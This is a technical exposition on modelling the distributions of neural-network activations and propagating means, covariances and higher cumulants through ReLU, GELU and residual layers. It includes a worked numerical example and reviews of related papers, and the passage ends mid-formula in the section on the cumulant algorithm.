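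A full Gaussian includes every covariance. At width 4,096 there are 8.4 million of them, which take up about 34 megabytes, so storage is not a problem for one layer, but computation can be. According to Wright and colleagues, carrying a covariance matrix through a layer with an n × n weight matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, while a method that uses s random samples takes on the order of sn². Ignoring constant factors, the covariance matrix at width 4,096 takes as much computation as about 4,096 samples, so it is worth using only if it gives a better answer than they would. Estimating the matrix from recorded activations also requires more than 4,096 activation vectors, or the matrix has no inverse. A full Gaussian over a whole text is impractical. With 2,048 tokens, a single layer has 8.4 million activations and 35 trillion covariances, so most people model one token at a time and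 lose the relations between tokens.

A low-rank covariance plus a diagonal one is a compromise between a diagonal covariance and a full one. Factor analysis writes a layer's activations as x = μ + Wz + ε, where z is a short vector of independent standard Gaussian variables and ε is independent Gaussian noise in each unit. The covariance is then WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. With ten factors, describing a layer of width 4,096 takes about 49,000 numbers, and calculations that would otherwise require inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix require inverting only a 10 × 10 one. The model leaves out any correlations that the ten factors don't capture.

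All these families have a single centre, whereas activations in language models tend to form clusters. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of low-rank Gaussians by maximum likelihood to 100 million activations from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had between 1,000 and 32,000 components, with ten factors per component. Some components covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. Even with low-rank components, the largest mixture for Llama contains about 1.4 billion numbers.

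The components' covariances matter as well as their centres. Shafran and colleagues tested whether changing selected parts of an activation changed Gemma's answers in the intended way. On questions about a city's continent, country or language, the centres alone worked about as well as the full mixture. On multiple-choice questions, dropping the variation around the centres cut accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent. This is evidence that the mixture captures something the network uses, but it doesn't show that the mixture gives rare activations the right probabilities.

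Sparse feature models describe an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a list of mostly zero coefficients. To get a probability distribution over activations, the forecaster also needs a distribution over the coefficients. Wu mentions sums of independent one-dimensional features as one possible family. Such sums produce heavy tails because most features are off most of the time. But the features may not be independent, the reconstruction is imperfect, and some features in the dictionary can go unused. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that with identical settings, almost every feature was in use on the language model GPT-2, while 72 per cent never switched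 on for the protein model AlphaFold3.

The most flexible option is to train another neural network to generate activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. They mixed each activation with Gaussian noise in a random proportion and trained the models to predict the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate an activation, they started from pure noise and moved step by step in the direction opposite to the predicted one.

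They judged the results mainly by the Fréchet distance, which compares two samples through their means and covariances:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. On the smaller Llama, with 2,048 activations per token, the distance between generated and real activations was 0.53 for their best model, compared with 1.99 for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. Two samples of real activations differed by 0.22. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure for similar models of protein networks. But the formula contains nothing except means and covariances, so an ordinary Gaussian fitted to the training activations should score close to 0.22. A low Fréchet distance is therefore no evidence that a diffusion model captures the shape of the distribution better than a Gaussian does.

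Luo and colleagues also ran a test that is more sensitive to the distribution's shape. They mixed real activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama half-and-half with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the results back into Llama. Llama's average prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Since each denoised activation started from a real one, the test doesn't measure how often the diffusion model would generate rare activations by itself. There is also no formula for the next layer's average under such a model, so a forecaster has to estimate it by sampling.

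### What activations in trained transformers look like

Much of the evidence about how activations are distributed comes from research on quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits and works badly when a few of them are very large. Researchers usually measure how heavy a distribution's tails are by its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails. Some researchers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis.

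In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and found that its activations had an average kurtosis of 1,657 on the first token of a text and 352 on later tokens. The largest activation in a layer averaged about 57,000 on the first token and 7,000 on the others. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports that the largest 1 per cent of coordinates accounted for 15 per cent of the sum of squared activations at a transformer's input and 55 per cent at layer 11.

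These figures don't rule out a Gaussian model, because Kaul and colleagues calculated kurtosis across the coordinates of one token, whereas a forecaster needs to know how each coordinate varies across inputs. Their simplified model, which has one large constant coordinate plus standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate, shows the difference. Its kurtosis across coordinates grows in proportion to the width, yet across inputs it is Gaussian, with a large mean in one coordinate. They also report that the same coordinates are large whatever the input. A Gaussian with the right means can accommodate that, provided the forecaster models the first token separately. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the start token out of their training data.

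Measurements of single coordinates across tokens are more relevant, and the results vary between models. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis above 30 in models with standard attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, and below 10 in models with linear attention, a simplified version. Kurtosis was highest in the attention layers. *DartQuant* (2025) describes the activations of several language models as close to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. A Laplace variable exceeds five standard deviations about 1,500 times as often as a Gaussian one.

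Simon and colleagues studied 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genetic models. In most of them, the excess kurtosis of the coordinates was below about 0.3. They also tested random weighted sums of the coordinates, which resemble the pre-activations of a next layer with random weights. The largest of 100,000 Gaussian values should lie about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The typical maximum was close to that in layer 8 of the protein model ESM3, but it was 8.0 standard deviations in layer 29, although the excess kurtosis of the coordinates there was only 1.11.

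The central limit theorem implies that sums of hundreds of coordinates in layer 29 would be almost Gaussian if the coordinates were independent and had similar variances. The sums were not almost Gaussian, so either a few coordinates account for most of the variance or many become large together. In both cases, the Gaussian approximation is less accurate than the layer's width suggests.

Training choices cause much of the trouble with large coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), kurtosis in their largest model fell to about 3 with no loss of accuracy. Park and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for their training method and 1,819 for standard models. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025)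 found that altering the architecture can help too. But most developers still train transformers with Adam, the optimiser that Kaul and colleagues identify as the main cause of large coordinates, or with a variant of it, so a forecaster can't assume that a model's activations will be free of them.

### Updating on a partial measurement

Sometimes a forecaster has measured some of a layer's activations and wants to predict the rest. With a Gaussian there is an exact formula. Divide the activations into an observed group o and an unobserved group u, and divide the means and covariances to match. After someone measures xₒ, the unobserved activations are still Gaussian, with

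mean μᵤ + ΣᵤₒΣₒₒ⁻¹(xₒ − μₒ) and covariance Σᵤᵤ − ΣᵤₒΣₒₒ⁻¹Σₒᵤ.

If two jointly Gaussian activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, then the second equals 0.8 times the first plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the first. Because the activations are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is also independent of the first. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Learning that the first activation is +1 therefore moves the second's mean from 0 to 0.8 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. Under a model with independent units, the second's mean and standard deviation would stay at 0 and 1.

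In the Gaussian formula, the measured value affects the mean but not the remaining variance. This can be badly wrong when activations share a scale that varies between tokens. Suppose that two uncorrelated activations both have variance 0.5 on 90 per cent of tokens and 5.5 on the other 10 per cent, which makes their overall variance 1. A Gaussian model leaves the second activation's variance at 1 whatever the value of the first. In fact, the second activation's variance is about 0.66 when the first is 0 and about 5.5 when the first is 3, because a token with a value of 3 almost certainly belongs to the 10 per cent.

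A mixture model handles this by using Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each component and applying the Gaussian formula within each. The example is realistic, since Simon and colleagues found that the overall size of the activations varies greatly from token to token in some vision models and moderately in GPT-2, though hardly at all in ESM3.

### Checking the choice

The standard check is held-out likelihood, the average log-density that a fitted distribution gives to activations not used in the fitting. It is lower both for families that are too simple and for families with so many parameters that they fit noise in the sample. For the two activations with correlation 0.8, it should be 0.51 higher per observation under the joint Gaussian than under the independent one, the same as the difference in entropy.

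Log-likelihood is averaged over all the values, so rare events barely affect it. Under a standard Gaussian, one value at eight standard deviations among 100,000 lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.0003, yet the chance of seeing even one value that high in such a sample is about 6 in 100 billion. It therefore helps to compare the tails directly, as Simon and colleagues did by comparing the largest values of many random sums with the Gaussian prediction.

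One can also test a distribution at one layer by using it to predict the means at the next and comparing them with the recorded means. The comparison has to come after the non-linear function, because the mean of a weighted sum depends only on the means of its terms, and any distribution with the correct means would predict it correctly. After a ReLU, a standard Gaussian pre-activation has a mean of 0.40, and a Laplace one with the same mean and variance has a mean of 0.35. Using the Gaussian when the Laplace is correct therefore overestimates the mean after the ReLU by about 13 per cent, but underestimates the probability of exceeding five standard deviations by a factor of about 1,500. A Gaussian may be good enough for predicting an average output even when it is useless for predicting a rare one.

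Simon and colleagues also predicted what share of next-layer ReLU units with random weights would stay off for every one of 100,000 inputs, a share that depends on the tails of the distribution. Each unit's pre-activation has a constant part, which comes from the mean activations, and a part that varies with the input. Let γ be the length of the vector of mean activations divided by the length of the vector of their standard deviations. If the varying part is Gaussian, the share of units that stay off is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. This share is about 1 in 100,000 for γ = 1 and 39 per cent for γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3.

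The formula was accurate to within 1 per cent for layers with almost no excess kurtosis. In some layers of ESM3 and a related protein model, 5 to 15 per cent fewer units stayed off than the formula predicted, because occasional extreme inputs switched them on.

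## Carrying mean and covariance through the layers

Covariance propagation models each layer of a network as a multivariate Gaussian and computes its mean and covariance from those of the layer before. Wright and colleagues trace versions of the procedure to Frey and Hinton and to Gast and Roth. Frey and Hinton's 1999 paper gave the first formula for the mean of a ReLU unit in a neural network. Gast and Roth used the procedure in 2018 to train networks that output a variance with each prediction, but they carried only means and variances through the layers. Covariances are harder to calculate, and most of the later mathematics deals with them.

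### One layer at a time

Suppose the activations x of one layer have mean m and covariance matrix S. The next layer's pre-activations are z = Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is a vector of constants called biases. The mean of z is Wm + b, so z deviates from its mean by W(x − m). Multiplying this deviation by its transpose and averaging gives the covariance of z, which is WSWᵀ. Both formulas are exact for any distribution of x with mean m and covariance S.

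The ReLU is harder, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of the pre-activation. Covariance propagation assumes that this distribution is Gaussian. Write a single pre-activation as z = m + su, where m and s are now that unit's own mean and standard deviation and u is a standard Gaussian variable. The ReLU keeps z when u is above −m/s and otherwise returns zero, so its mean is

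∫ (m + su) φ(u) du, taken from −m/s to infinity,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The first part of the integral is m times the probability that the unit is on, which is Φ(m/s). For the second part, uφ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u), so the integral of uφ(u) is φ(m/s). The mean activation is therefore

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s).

The same method gives the average squared activation,

(m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s),

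and subtracting the square of the mean leaves the variance. With m = 0 and s = 5, these formulas give the mean of 1.99 and variance of 8.5 found earlier for the small network.

Many language models use the GELU, zΦ(z), a smooth alternative to the ReLU. For a Gaussian pre-activation with mean m and variance s², Wright and colleagues derive the GELU's mean as mΦ(m/t) + (s²/t)φ(m/t), where t = √(1 + s²). When m = 0 and s = 1, this is 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the ReLU.

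### The covariance of two units

Two units in the same layer usually have correlated pre-activations, and the next layer needs the covariance of their activations, a₁ and a₂. If ρ is the correlation of the pre-activations, Wright and colleagues prove that

Cov(a₁, a₂) = Σ (ρᵏ/k!) · (s₁ᵏ ∂ᵏE[a₁]/∂m₁ᵏ) · (s₂ᵏ ∂ᵏE[a₂]/∂m₂ᵏ),

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and E[a₁] is the mean activation as a function of m₁ and s₁. The formula holds for any non-linear function that acts on each unit separately and whose mean has the required derivatives. For the ReLU, the first derivative of the mean is Φ(m/s) and the second is φ(m/s)/s, so the series begins

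ρs₁s₂Φ(m₁/s₁)Φ(m₂/s₂) + ½ρ²s₁s₂φ(m₁/s₁)φ(m₂/s₂).

The first term is what we would get if we replaced each ReLU with a straight line whose slope is the fraction of the time the unit is on. The remaining terms correct for the ReLU's bend at zero.

For two pre-activations with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the first term gives a covariance of 0.1250. The second term adds 0.0199, the third is zero and the fourth adds 0.0004. The total is 0.1453, which is correct to four decimal places. Wright and colleagues varied both means between −5 and 5 and found a largest error of 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An approximation that Anqi Wu, Nowozin and colleagues published in 2019 had a largest error of 0.116.

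The series converges more slowly when the correlation is close to 1 or −1. With mean 0, variance 1 and correlation −1, the true covariance is −0.159, but one term gives −0.250, two give −0.170 and four give −0.164.

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, avoid cutting off a series. Let α₁ = m₁/s₁, α₂ = m₂/s₂ and r = √(1 − ρ²). For the ReLU, their formula for the average product E[a₁a₂] is

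(m₁m₂ + ρs₁s₂)Φ₂ + m₂s₁φ(α₁)Φ((α₂ − ρα₁)/r) + m₁s₂φ(α₂)Φ((α₁ − ρα₂)/r) + s₁s₂r²φ₂.

Here Φ₂ is the probability that both units are on, and φ₂ is the joint density of two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, evaluated at (α₁, α₂). Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. Kuang and Lin give similar formulas for the GELU, the sine and two step-like functions. They mention that the ReLU result can also be derived from Muthén's 1990 work on censored Gaussian variables.

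The calculation is exact except for numerical error in Φ₂, which has no elementary formula. Kuang and Lin rewrite Φ₂ as an integral over one variable and evaluate the integrand at ten points. Wu thinks an estimate can use such numerical methods, or even sampling, and still be mechanistic. The problem has only two dimensions, so a routine can cover nearly all of the space and has little need to generalise to unexamined regions.

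Kuang and Lin also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to the non-linear part: g(x) = ReLU(Ax + b) + Cx + d. Transformers use these connections throughout. The means of the two parts add, but the variance also depends on the covariance between them. For a Gaussian input, the covariance of ReLU(z₁) with another variable z₂ is Cov(z₁, z₂)·Φ(m₁/s₁). In the layer ReLU(x) + x with a standard Gaussian x, the ReLU part has variance 0.34, the linear part has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The total variance is therefore 0.34 + 1 + 2·0.5 = 2.34, compared with 1.34 if the covariance is left out.

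### A worked example

Let x be a standard Gaussian input. The hidden units are a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output is ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1). Since a₁ + a₂ = |x|, the output is |x| − 1 when |x| exceeds 1 and zero otherwise. Its true mean is 2(φ(1) − Φ(−1)) = 2(0.2420 − 0.1587) = 0.167.

The crudest estimate treats every quantity as if it always equalled its mean. With the input at its mean of 0, both hidden units are 0, their sum minus 1 is −1, and the output is 0. The estimate is still 0 with the correct hidden means. Each is φ(0) = 0.399, so the last pre-activation has mean 2·0.399 − 1 = −0.202, and applying the ReLU to that mean gives 0.

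A better estimate includes the variances but treats the hidden units as independent. Each unit's average square is 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The last pre-activation then has variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. The ReLU formula gives

−0.202·Φ(−0.245) + 0.826·φ(−0.245) = −0.082 + 0.320 = 0.238.

The two hidden units are not independent, because they are never on together. Their product is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Covariance propagation adds twice this to the variance, which becomes 0.682 − 0.318 = 0.363, and the standard deviation falls to 0.603. The estimate is now

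−0.202·Φ(−0.335) + 0.603·φ(−0.335) = −0.075 + 0.227 = 0.153.

| Method | Mean of last pre-activation | Its standard deviation | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means alone | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent Gaussians | −0.202 | 0.826 | 0.238 |
| Covariance propagation | −0.202 | 0.603 | 0.153 |
| True values | −0.202 | 0.603 | 0.167 |

The independent model's estimate is 43 per cent too high, and the estimate from covariance propagation is 8 per cent too low. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 640 runs to match the typical error of covariance propagation, and about 24 to match that of the independent model.

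### Where the error enters

In this example, covariance propagation computes the mean and standard deviation of the last pre-activation exactly, so all of its error comes from treating |x| − 1 as Gaussian. The Gaussian puts 9 per cent of its probability below −1, where the true variable never falls. It also makes the output positive 37 per cent of the time instead of 32 per cent, but gives an average positive output of 0.41 instead of 0.53. These two errors partly cancel in the mean output.

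Wu's deduction-projection estimators combine exact deduction steps with projection steps, which introduce all of the error. For example, a projection step might replace |x| − 1 with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Without projection, the calculation would usually be far too long.

With Gaussian inputs, the pre-activations of the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian. The means and covariances computed for that layer's activations are therefore exact, and so are those for the next layer's pre-activations. The first error appears at the second ReLU, because its inputs aren't Gaussian. Kuang and Lin point out that a network with one hidden layer and a linear output therefore has no error in its output mean and variance.

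Accuracy also depends on how the projection is done. Wu describes a variant that avoids Φ₂ by applying the ReLU to one unit at a time and projecting back to a Gaussian after each. He expects it to be less accurate because it projects more often. Within a single layer, it gives the same covariances between units as the first term of the series from Wright and colleagues. In the worked example, it gives a covariance of −0.25, which reduces the last standard deviation to 0.426 and the estimated output to 0.088. This estimate is about half the true value and slightly worse than the one from assuming independence.

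The projection error can be arbitrarily large. Kuang and Lin construct a network whose hidden unit equals 2 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit returns a weight w if the hidden unit exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the true output is always 0. But if the hidden unit is 0 or 2 with equal probability, it has mean 1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3 per cent of the time. Covariance propagation therefore estimates a mean output of about 0.023w, an error that grows in proportion to w.

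In a deep network, each layer adds a new projection error and also passes on the errors from earlier layers. Kuang and Lin express this as

Δₖ ≤ CₖΔₖ₋₁ + Eₖ,

where Δₖ is the distance between the true and the approximate distribution at layer k, Eₖ is the new projection error, and Cₖ limits how much the layer can magnify an existing error. They use this to prove that, when the input varies only slightly, the error shrinks in proportion to the fourth power of the input's standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation thus makes the error about 16 times smaller. For linearization, which replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input, halving it generally makes the error only 4 times smaller. The proof requires a non-linear function with four bounded derivatives. This includes the GELU but excludes the ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

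### Tests on whole networks

Wright and colleagues compared their method with 75,000 Monte Carlo runs on ReLU networks with random weights and 100 units in each hidden layer. They repeated the comparison 200 times, each with a different Gaussian input distribution. For the eight-layer networks, the ratio of the sampled mean to the calculated mean averaged 1.000. The same ratio for the variance averaged 1.016, with a standard deviation of 0.017 over the repetitions. An older method by Bibi and colleagues, which approximates the network with a simpler piecewise-linear function, had an average variance ratio of 1.067 but a standard deviation of 0.419.

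They also added Gaussian noise to test images for a convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The average variance ratios for the ten output logits were between 1.001 and 1.009, compared with 1.38 to 1.73 for the older method. In both tests every average variance ratio was above 1, so covariance propagation slightly underestimated the spread. The digit test is good evidence that the method can predict how noise around a known image affects a trained network. Predicting the outputs over all images is a different problem, because the images do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

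Kuang and Lin tested a wider range of networks, all with three inputs and one output. Some had five hidden layers of 400 units and others had twenty layers of 100. For each shape, they varied the non-linear function, whether the network had residual connections, and whether its weights were random or trained, which gave 36 networks. They tested each network with input variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, for a total of 108 cases. To score a method, they took the Gaussian with the true output mean and variance, estimated from a very large sample, and computed its KL divergence from the Gaussian the method produced.

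The competitors included linearization and the unscented transform, which runs a network with n inputs on 2n + 1 chosen points and takes a weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. At the largest input variance, the median ratio of linearization's divergence to that of exact moment matching was 340. For two versions of the unscented transform, the median ratios were 33 and 2,000. Even at the smallest variance, where linearization should do best, it did worse than exact moment matching in all 32 cases where it gave a finite result.

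This score measures only the mean and variance, so a good result gives little information about the tails of the output distribution. Kuang and Lin measured the fit to the full distribution separately. The trained networks are also a weak test, because Kuang and Lin trained each one to reproduce ten random pairs of inputs and outputs, which contain none of the regularities that a network learns from images or text.

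### Splitting the Gaussian at each ReLU

A single Gaussian poorly describes a unit that is off half the time. Wu therefore tried a mixture of Gaussians, in a method he calls Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning. At each ReLU, the method splits every component into one part for the inputs that switch the unit on and one for those that leave it off, so the ReLU is linear on each part. It computes the probability, mean and covariance of each part and treats the part as a new Gaussian. Since each ReLU doubles the number of components, the method keeps only the most probable ones, 10,000 in most of his experiments.

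Splitting does not remove the projection error, because half of a Gaussian isn't Gaussian. In the worked example, the estimate remains 0.153 after splitting. The positive half of x has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363, so subtracting 1 gives the same Gaussian as before, and the negative half gives that Gaussian too.

Wu used the method to train small recurrent networks, which read a list of numbers one at a time and update a few hidden units after each. The networks had to give the position of the second-largest number in a list of standard Gaussian values. They were too small to do this perfectly, and the aim was to make them right as often as possible. Accuracy on a sample of lists is hard to improve by gradient descent because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes an answer, so the gradient is zero. Accuracy calculated from the weights changes smoothly and has a useful gradient.

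He first trained five networks of each size on cross-entropy loss, which rewards giving the correct answer a high probability. He kept the most accurate network of each size and trained it further on each of several objectives. For lists of three numbers and three hidden units, he could calculate the accuracy exactly by adding up areas on a sphere. Training on this exact value raised accuracy from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent, while training on a smoothed version of accuracy, estimated from samples, raised it by 0.93 percentage points. Training on the exact value was unstable, and accuracy soon fell to 83.1 per cent when he continued.

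For longer lists, Wu needed the mixture estimate. He tested 16 network sizes, with lists of four to eight numbers and three to six hidden units. Both the mixture estimate and the smoothed sampling objective usually produced more accurate networks than cross-entropy alone. The mixture estimate beat the smoothed objective at some sizes, including lists of four numbers with three hidden units. Wu regards this as the first compelling case of a deductive estimator beating a standard machine-learning method. The comparison with cross-entropy supports him, though the smoothed objective did better than the mixture estimate at most sizes.

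The experiment shows that the estimate is a useful training target, which requires less accuracy than forecasting does. Wu notes two flaws in the underlying calculation. It assigns a positive probability even to regions that no input can reach, and its result depends on the order in which it applies the constraints that define a region.

### Attention, softmax and normalization

The formulas so far apply to functions that act on each unit separately. A transformer also contains operations that mix units non-linearly, such as attention. Attention scores pairs of tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors, uses the softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For a Gaussian score with mean m and standard deviation s, the exponential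 has mean exp(m + s²/2), but no one has a formula for the mean of the ratio. Kuang and Lin call softmax, including attention, an open problem.

Wright and colleagues point out that a softmax at the very end of a network is less of an obstacle, because one can stop at the logits. There is also a good approximation when only two outputs are possible. The probability of the first is then the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), of the difference d between the two logits. This function is close to a rescaled Φ, whose mean under a Gaussian is known. If d has mean m and standard deviation s, the average probability is approximately

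Φ(m/√(8/π + s²)).

With m = 2 and s = 2, this gives 0.783, and the correct value is 0.775. Applying the logistic function to the mean of d would give 0.881. The approximation takes almost no compute, but it doesn't extend directly to attention over thousands of tokens.

For attention, a forecaster can use the general-purpose methods, which need only the ability to run the layer or differentiate it. Linearization is accurate when the scores vary little but can fail badly otherwise. Kuang and Lin show this with the function sin(x), where linearizing at x = 0 makes the output variance equal to the input variance, however large, while the true variance never exceeds one half. The unscented transform can miss the variation completely if the function returns the same value at all the points it uses. It also needs too many points here, since the 8.4 million activations of a 2,048-token text would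 require about 16.8 million runs of the layer. A forecaster can also draw samples from the Gaussian at the layer's input, run them through the layer and measure the mean and covariance of the results. This works for any component, but it reintroduces sampling error, and inferring correlations from the samples breaks the Alignment Research Center's rule for mechanistic estimates.

Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Only the subtraction is linear. In a wide layer whose units depend only weakly on one another, the divisor hardly varies between inputs, so treating it as a constant adds almost no error or computation. This approximation is less reliable in models where the overall size of the activations varies from token to token, as Simon and colleagues found in some vision models.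 Batch normalization is easier to handle because it uses stored constants after training, which makes it linear. Max pooling, which keeps the larger of two activations, can be rewritten as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), but this requires an extra projection.

### The cost beside a forward pass

Carrying only the means takes about as much computation as a forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input. Adding variances roughly doubles the computation, since the variances need a second multiplication, by the squared weights. Carrying a full covariance matrix through a layer of width n takes on the order of n³ operations, because it requires two matrix products that together take about as much computation as 2n forward passes through the layer. The covariances of about n²/2 pairs of units also have to be carried through the non-linear function. Carrying a covariance matrix through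 linearized layers takes on the order of n³ operations per layer as well, although for a network with one output, a single backward pass gives the gradient that linearization needs.

Kuang and Lin timed their covariance propagation method on residual networks with the GELU. It took 88 milliseconds on the network of width 400 and 24 on the deeper network of width 100, while 65,536 sampled runs took 1.79 and 0.88 seconds. In the time their method took, sampling could have completed about 3,200 runs of the wide network or 1,800 of the deep one. Kuang and Lin argue that their method has a larger advantage on networks with many inputs because the computation Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Estimating a mean output does not in general require such growth, because sampling's 1/N error rate does not depend on the number of inputs.

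## Correcting for activations that are not Gaussian

In the worked example, covariance propagation calculated the correct mean and variance of the last pre-activation, |x| − 1, but still underestimated the mean output by 8 per cent. The error arose because the method treats |x| − 1 as Gaussian, and therefore symmetric, when its distribution is lopsided. A forecaster can correct for this by tracking a few more numbers about each layer, called cumulants, which measure how far the layer's distribution departs from a Gaussian.

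Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 for arithmetic circuits, which only add and multiply. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) explained how to apply the method to MLPs, although its implementation and error analysis concentrate on the mean and covariance. Wu and colleagues extended the method to cumulants of any order in wide networks with random weights, and worked out how fast the error falls as the number of orders increases.

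### Cumulants

The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. Higher orders come from the averages of longer products. For three activations,

E[X₁X₂X₃] = κ₁₂₃ + κ₁κ₂₃ + κ₂κ₁₃ + κ₃κ₁₂ + κ₁κ₂κ₃.

The average of X₁X₂X₃ has one term for each way of dividing the three activations into groups. The cumulant κ₁ is the mean of X₁, κ₂₃ is the covariance of X₂ and X₃, and the third-order cumulant κ₁₂₃ is the part of the average that the means and covariances don't account for. The partition formula extends this to k activations. The average of their product is the sum, over all ways of dividing them into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants.

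The same activation may appear more than once in the product. If all three factors are X₁, the formula gives the third cumulant of X₁, which is its average cubed deviation from the mean. This cumulant is positive when the distribution's longer tail is on the right. Dividing the fourth cumulant of a single activation by the square of its variance gives the activation's excess kurtosis.

Cumulants above the second order are all zero for a Gaussian, so covariance propagation amounts to ignoring them. They also pass through a linear layer by a simple rule. If z = Wx, then

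κ[zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ] = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₖ꜀ κ[xₐ, xᵦ, x꜀],

where the sum runs over every choice of three units a, b and c in the earlier layer. This is the rule WSWᵀ for covariances with a third copy of W. It follows from the fact that cumulants are multilinear, meaning linear in each of their arguments, and it is exact for any distribution.

In the worked example, the last pre-activation is a₁ + a₂ − 1, so its third cumulant is

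κ[a₁,a₁,a₁] + 3κ[a₁,a₁,a₂] + 3κ[a₁,a₂,a₂] + κ[a₂,a₂,a₂].

The first and last terms are 0.3265 each, and the two mixed cumulants are −0.0725 each, which gives 0.653 − 0.435 = 0.218. Treating a₁ and a₂ as independent would leave out the mixed cumulants and give 0.653, about three times the correct value.

Fischer and colleagues constructed a data set whose classes differ only in their third- and higher-order cumulants. Because the classes share the same mean and covariance, covariance propagation based on those two statistics alone would predict the same outputs for every class.

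### Hermite expansions

Multilinearity does not help with the ReLU, so the non-linear step needs another tool. The Hermite polynomials begin

1, u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u, u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

Write Heₖ for the one of degree k. When u is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials has average zero, and so does each polynomial after the first. A non-linear function f of a pre-activation z = m + su can be expanded as

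f(z) = Σ (cₖ/k!) sᵏ Heₖ(u), with cₖ = E[f(m + su) Heₖ(u)]/sᵏ,

where the average that defines cₖ is over a standard Gaussian u. The coefficient c₀ is the mean activation for a Gaussian pre-activation, and cₖ is the kth derivative of that mean with respect to m. These derivatives already appeared in the covariance series from Wright and colleagues. For the ReLU with m = 0 and s = 1, the coefficients from c₀ to c₄ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399.

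Now suppose that the pre-activation isn't Gaussian, but m and s are still its mean and standard deviation. We can keep the same coefficients and average each term over the true distribution of u. Since u has mean 0 and variance 1, the averages of u and u² − 1 are still zero. The average of u³ − 3u is κ₃/s³, where κ₃ is the third cumulant of the pre-activation, and the average of u⁴ − 6u² + 3 is κ₄/s⁴. So

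E[f(z)] = c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

The first term is the estimate from covariance propagation, and the others correct it. For the ReLU, c₃ = −mφ(m/s)/s³. In the worked example, m = −0.202 and s = 0.603, so c₃ is 0.348 and the first correction is 0.348·0.218/6, or 0.0126. Adding it raises the estimate from 0.153 to 0.165. The true value is 0.167, so the error drops from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

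The Hermite coefficients fully account for the mean and variance, so the series expands only in quantities that are small in a wide random network. A Taylor series does not exist for the ReLU at its corner. Even for a smooth function, it would contain infinitely many terms built from means and variances, which do not shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting it off anywhere would leave a large error.

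### The algorithm

Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order K. The input is a standard Gaussian, so its covariance matrix is the identity and all its other cumulants are zero. At each linear layer, the algorithm applies the multilinear rule to the cumulants of orders 1 to K. At each non-linear function, it computes the cumulants of the activations from the Hermite coefficients and the cumulants of the pre-activations. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated mean outputs. Eric (2025) classes the method as mechanistic in *ARC progress update*.

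The non-linear step uses a formula with one term for each way of linking the units through cumulants of their pre-activations. For three different units i, j and k, the leading terms are

κ[aᵢ, aⱼ, aₖ] ≈ c₁(i)c₁(j)c₁(k) κ[zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ] + c₂(i)c₁(j)c₁(k) VᵢⱼVᵢₖ + two similar terms,

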